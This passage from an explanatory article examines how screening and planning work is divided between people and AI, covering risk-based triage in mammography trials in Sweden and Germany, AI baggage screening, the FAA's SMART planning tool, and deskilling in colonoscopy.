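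Fewer than one in 100 of these alarms led to a cancer diagnosis, but nearly two-thirds of the alarms took no more than 30 seconds to review. Based on the recorded times, all the reviews together took at most about 18 hours, or less than two hours per cancer found. If three people attended every review, that would be about five hours of staff time per cancer found. In more than half of the cases they dismissed, the reviewers saw that the suspicious area had not changed since an earlier mammogram.

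Adding a reader does not save work, so de Vries and colleagues also simulated ways of removing one. In the simplest simulation, the AI replaced the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first that the mammogram was clear. That would have cut readings by 37 percent and recalls by 12 percent without missing any cancer that routine reading had found. Combined with the extra read, this approach would have found 10 percent more cancers with up to 31 percent fewer readings.

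The simulation assumes that the first radiologist would read a mammogram the same way if no colleague were going to read it too. But some radiologists might take more care as the only human reader, and others might leave more of the work to the AI.

### Sorting women by risk

The strongest evidence on any of these arrangements comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in southwest Sweden that assigned 105,934 women either to double reading or to a system in which AI determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram. A commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

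| Risk score | Radiologists who read it | Further help from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | None |
| 8 or 9 | One | Marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1 percent | Two | Marks, and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false |

The 16 radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading. All but two had more than five years' experience.

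If one radiologist reads each of nine-tenths of the mammograms and two read each of the rest, 10 women need 11 readings, 45 percent fewer than the 20 needed when two radiologists read every mammogram. The actual reduction was 44 percent, with 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other. The saving in hours was probably smaller, because most of the readings avoided were of low-risk mammograms, which are usually quick to read.

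Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the double-reading group. They recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the other, so with AI they found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms.

Cancers that screening misses often appear before the next appointment. These interval cancers were the trial's main measure of safety. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000).

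The researchers designed the trial to show that the AI arrangement was non-inferior to double reading, which they defined in advance as leading to no more than 20 percent more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The arrangement passed because the whole interval was within the 20 percent limit. The trial rules out a large increase in interval cancers but does not show a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but may not hold elsewhere.

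The 20 percent margin implies that up to about 3.5 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women would be acceptable in exchange for the roughly 9,200 readings per 10,000 that the arrangement saved. At that limit, there would be one more interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on what radiologists would do with the time.

Radiologists also found a larger share of the cancers in the AI group, 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent in the other group. But the two groups should have started with about the same number of tumors, and finding 76 more at screening in the AI group led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference between those two numbers. Some of the other extra tumors would probably have shown up at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the women who had them. According to *Augmentation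 or erosion?*, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received treatment they did not need.

### How a misleading aid can help a program

In experiments with planted errors, radiologists using AI found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed than radiologists did without it. MASAI's results are compatible with that, because a screening program that uses AI can miss some of those cancers and still find more cancers overall. The invented figures below illustrate this for 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, and an AI that gives 68 of those 80 its highest score.

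| | Cancers | Found by double reading | Found with AI sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth by risk score | 68 | 50 | 58 |
| Other nine-tenths | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 59 (74%) | 64 (80%) |

In this example, radiologists find half of the cancers that the AI scored too low, compared with three-quarters without it. One person reads those mammograms instead of two, and the low score may falsely reassure that reader. But the radiologists find eight more of the cancers that the AI scored correctly, so they find five more overall. The totals are close to MASAI's, but it is impossible to tell from the overall rates in the trial papers whether the trial had the same pattern of gains and losses.

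A woman whose cancer the AI scores too low is worse off under this arrangement, even though it finds more cancers overall. But nobody can identify such women in advance, so before screening, each woman has a better chance of having a cancer found.

The arrangement could still fail elsewhere if a weaker AI gave low scores to more cancers, or if radiologists who had used the scores for years looked less carefully at low-risk mammograms than the trial's radiologists did. Results from routine use in Denmark are encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, the share of women with a false alarm fell from 2.4 to 1.6 percent, and reading fell by a third. Unlike MASAI, routine use has no randomly chosen comparison group, so other changes in the program could have contributed.

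### Clearing cases that no person sees

According to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, more than 99 percent of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on healthy women. A screening program could save much more of that time by letting AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms without a human reading them.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides the data to estimate what such a program would lose. The study covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI tagged about 57 percent of mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read them. It also alerted radiologists who had just cleared a mammogram it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists could choose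 for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. After adjustment for those choices, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

The late alerts appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knew how many of those women had cancer.

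Radiologists using the AI viewer read 154,891 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or 94 needless recalls per cancer. Each mammogram took 39 seconds to read on average, which adds up to about 84 hours per cancer found, or twice that where two people read each mammogram. Checking the Scottish AI's alarms took less than two hours per cancer.

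The researchers calculate that if the AI had cleared these women by itself, readings would have fallen by 57 percent and recalls by 15 percent. The program would have missed the 20 cancers, but detection would still have been 17 percent higher than without AI.

The AI probably tagged more cancers as normal than the 20 that radiologists found. Radiologists who used an ordinary viewer found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. At the higher rate, the AI group would have found 36.

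Automation bias in everyday work could explain those 16 cancers. But radiologists chose which viewer to use, and some switched to the ordinary one for mammograms that needed closer study, which would produce the same pattern. With only 45 cancers in all, the pattern could also be due to chance. Even if the tag accounted for all 16, the loss would be much smaller than the 204 cancers found after late alerts.

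Automatic clearance also depends on a threshold that may shift unnoticed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's AI was run at 12 British sites, its threshold needed resetting for the new images. The Scottish AI flagged 14.6 percent of mammograms, compared with 13.0 percent in an earlier study at the same site. Flagging more mammograms creates extra work, which staff soon notice. If the AI flags fewer, it clears more women with cancer, and staff see nothing wrong until the interval cancers appear.

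If a hospital asked radiologists to read a random sample of 10,000 mammograms that the AI had cleared, the sample would contain only one or two detectable cancers at the German rates, so a doubling of the AI's misses could easily look like chance. The hospital would get an earlier warning by watching for changes in the share of women the AI clears.

### Separate cases for doctors and AI

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in *Beyond Assistance* (2025) that doctors and AI should often do separate work instead of judging the same case together. In one of their proposals, AI handles the cases it can judge reliably and doctors handle the rest. Others split a single case, for example by having the AI gather the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan.

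Their argument rests on how poorly doctors combine AI's advice with their own judgement. In the chest x-ray experiment described earlier, radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76 percent with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. If doctors cannot tell when the AI's advice is better than their own judgement, involving them may only introduce errors.

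A system for detecting diabetic eye disease shows that the machine and the operator can work separately. In a trial that the same review describes, the system examined 900 people with diabetes, with no specialist checking its answers. It identified 87 percent of those with the disease and cleared 91 percent of those without it. The task was narrow and suited a program that could refer positive patients to a doctor.

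The first objection concerns how to assign the cases. An AI that chooses its own cases must be able to identify those it is likely to get wrong, because nobody will correct the mistakes it makes confidently. Doctors may also have information that the AI lacks, as the Scottish reviewers did when they compared a suspicious area with earlier mammograms. The 92 percent score came from written cases in which somebody had already collected and summarized the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

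The screening studies also suggest that doctors and AI can work well on the same case if the hospital controls when the doctor sees the advice. In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's marks only after finishing a first reading, and the German system raised alerts only after the radiologist had cleared the mammogram. But Pesapane and colleagues found that a first judgement gave little protection against wrong ratings, so timing cannot fully explain the good results. The German alerts were also rare, and 38 percent of the recalls that followed an accepted alert found a cancer, compared with under 15 percent of all recalls in the AI group.

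The case for separation is strongest where the AI is clearly better, a doctor's review adds little and someone measures the AI's errors. The German mammograms tagged as normal nearly meet those conditions. Jessie Gommers, first author on MASAI's final paper, said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

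### Airports that show officers only flagged images

Machines clear most checked luggage at American airports. The scanner sends a bag on to the aircraft if it finds nothing suspicious, and officers look at images only of bags that trigger an alarm. At the cabin-bag checkpoint, officers have traditionally looked at every image, partly because the explosives software could not find guns and knives.

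New software could change how work is divided in baggage screening. HSToday's *SeeTrue’s AI Screening Automation Software Achieves TSA Certification* reports that in 2026 SeeTrue's program became the first AI software for detecting prohibited items that TSA certified for use with one model of CT scanner. Airports in several World Cup host cities installed it before the tournament began in June. The software shows its results on the officer's screen, so for now it advises the officer who is reading the scan.

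Certification means the software met TSA's detection standard. SeeTrue also says the software speeds up checkpoints without requiring more staff, but the announcement gives no measurements to support this. It also gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot work out what share of alarms is true or how much an officer who saw only flagged images would miss.

The earlier example of 100,000 bags, with a cost ratio of 10,000 and a screener as good as the aid, shows what such an airport would gain and lose.

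| What the screener sees | Images to examine | Total cost, in needless searches |
|---|---|---|
| Every image | 100,000 | about 9,600 |
| Flagged images only | about 10,000 | about 14,800 |

Looking at the other 90,000 images prevents harm equal to about 5,200 needless searches. That is worthwhile only if the burden of looking at an image is less than about a seventeenth of the burden of a search. If a search takes three minutes, that is about 10 seconds, close to the time a screener actually spends on an image. Small changes in the aid's hit rate or in the value of a passenger's time could therefore change whether looking at these images is worthwhile.

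Screeners who saw only flagged images would also see dangerous items about nine times as often, which could reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. But any type of weapon the software had never learned to detect would pass through without anyone seeing it. An attacker who discovered such a gap could exploit it repeatedly, whereas tumors do not adapt to detection software.

### Planning traffic and separating aircraft

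In American air traffic control, the FAA recently began using AI for planning, which is a different job from the controller's. On September 21, 2026, it started using a system called SMART around Washington (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity. Staff can then change schedules and routes hours or days ahead. By November, the FAA had extended the system across the country, according to Broderick (2026) in *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*.

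SMART does not control aircraft, and FAA staff must review its recommendations. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, according to FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. SMART does not replace the conflict alert, because the alert concerns two particular aircraft in flight, while SMART analyzes traffic as a whole, mostly before takeoff.

Officials promised fewer delays, less stress for controllers and lower fares. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) made similar promises in June, when the agency awarded the contract to Air Space Intelligence. These were predictions by the system's buyer. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) puts the cost of the effort at $875 million and reports critics' view that it will not solve the larger problems of air traffic control. *Transportation works to ease fears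 about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who had doubts about the launch, said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of them.

Planning could still affect safety indirectly. If SMART spreads flights out, controllers will have fewer aircraft to handle at once and more time to check an alert. If it lets airlines fill spare capacity instead, controllers could be as busy as before. A wrong thunderstorm forecast could also send many aircraft into the same sector, and controllers would have to separate them without the extra time the plan was supposed to provide.

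### Whether cost and reversibility explain the division

A poor recommendation from SMART usually causes a delay, and staff have hours to correct it, while a controller's mistake can cause a collision within a minute. Other arrangements do not follow the simple rule this difference suggests, in which machines handle decisions where errors are minor and reversible and people keep the decisions that are dangerous and final.

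| Decision | Worst result of an error | Chance to correct it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a flight's schedule or route in advance | Delay or crowded airspace | Hours or days | Staff, advised by SMART |
| Keep two aircraft apart | Collision | Seconds to minutes | Controller |
| Avoid a collision in the last seconds | Collision | Almost none | TCAS, which pilots must follow |
| Pass a checked bag that raised no alarm | Loss of an aircraft | None once in flight | Machine |
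| Clear a low-risk mammogram | Later diagnosis, sometimes death | Symptoms or the next screening | Radiologist |

Machines make two of the three least reversible decisions in the table, while people still review flight schedules and low-risk mammograms, where there is more time to correct an error.

The division of work depends largely on whether a person can add anything in the time available. A controller can add little to TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, in the last seconds before a collision, and a screener may add little to the scan of an unflagged suitcase. With more time, controllers and radiologists can use information that their aids lack.

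The harm done by errors still matters, because it determines how much a person has to add to the machine's work. For the German mammograms tagged as normal, a screening program would have to weigh 20 cancers found against 1,885 needless recalls and at least 1,700 hours of reading. It would keep the radiologist if it considered a missed cancer far worse than a needless recall, but if it considered the difference smaller, it might do more good by moving those hours to women with higher scores.

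Reversibility matters most when an organization is unsure how good its machine is. A breast screening program that automatically cleared low-risk women could find its mistakes in the cancer registry and change course, though some women would already have been harmed. An airport cannot learn from missed bombs in the same way. By that reasoning, mammography should have been easier to automate than the screening of checked luggage. The opposite happened, perhaps because of the number of bags, the shortage of alternatives and the question of who would be liable for a cancer that nobody had looked for.

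### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator gets less practice as a result, but must still take over when the machine fails, which is usually when the work is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems may need more training than before.

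In a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before their clinics began using it routinely with those performed without AI afterward. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?* treats this result as unconfirmed because the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigned groups, and the patients or the workload may have changed between them. Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have grown used to software that pointed things out, and searched less actively on days when it was off. Researchers could distinguish lost skill from reduced attention by taking the AI away for several weeks, since attention should recover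 faster.

Doctors find more adenomas while the AI is working. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that the same review describes, the AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If that gain and the loss in the other study both applied at one hospital, the loss would outweigh the gain only if doctors worked without AI in more than about 70 percent of examinations. This comparison is rough because the two studies covered different groups of patients, and weaker skills might also reduce the gain by making doctors worse at finding what the AI misses.

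Sorting mammograms by risk would reduce radiologists' practice less than the drop in readings suggests. In the invented example of 10,000 women, radiologists who double-read every mammogram see a cancer 160 times in 20,000 readings. With sorting, they see one 148 times in 11,000. They lose nearly half of their practice with healthy breasts, but hardly any with cancer. They do lose practice at reading without the AI's score, and they would need that practice if the software failed or became less accurate.

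A hospital could preserve that practice by withholding the AI from a random 5 percent of mammograms and having two radiologists read them. If the difference in MASAI held, screening would find about 0.7 fewer cancers per 10,000 women. In return, the hospital would learn each year how well its radiologists read unaided, and could arrange more training if their performance fell.
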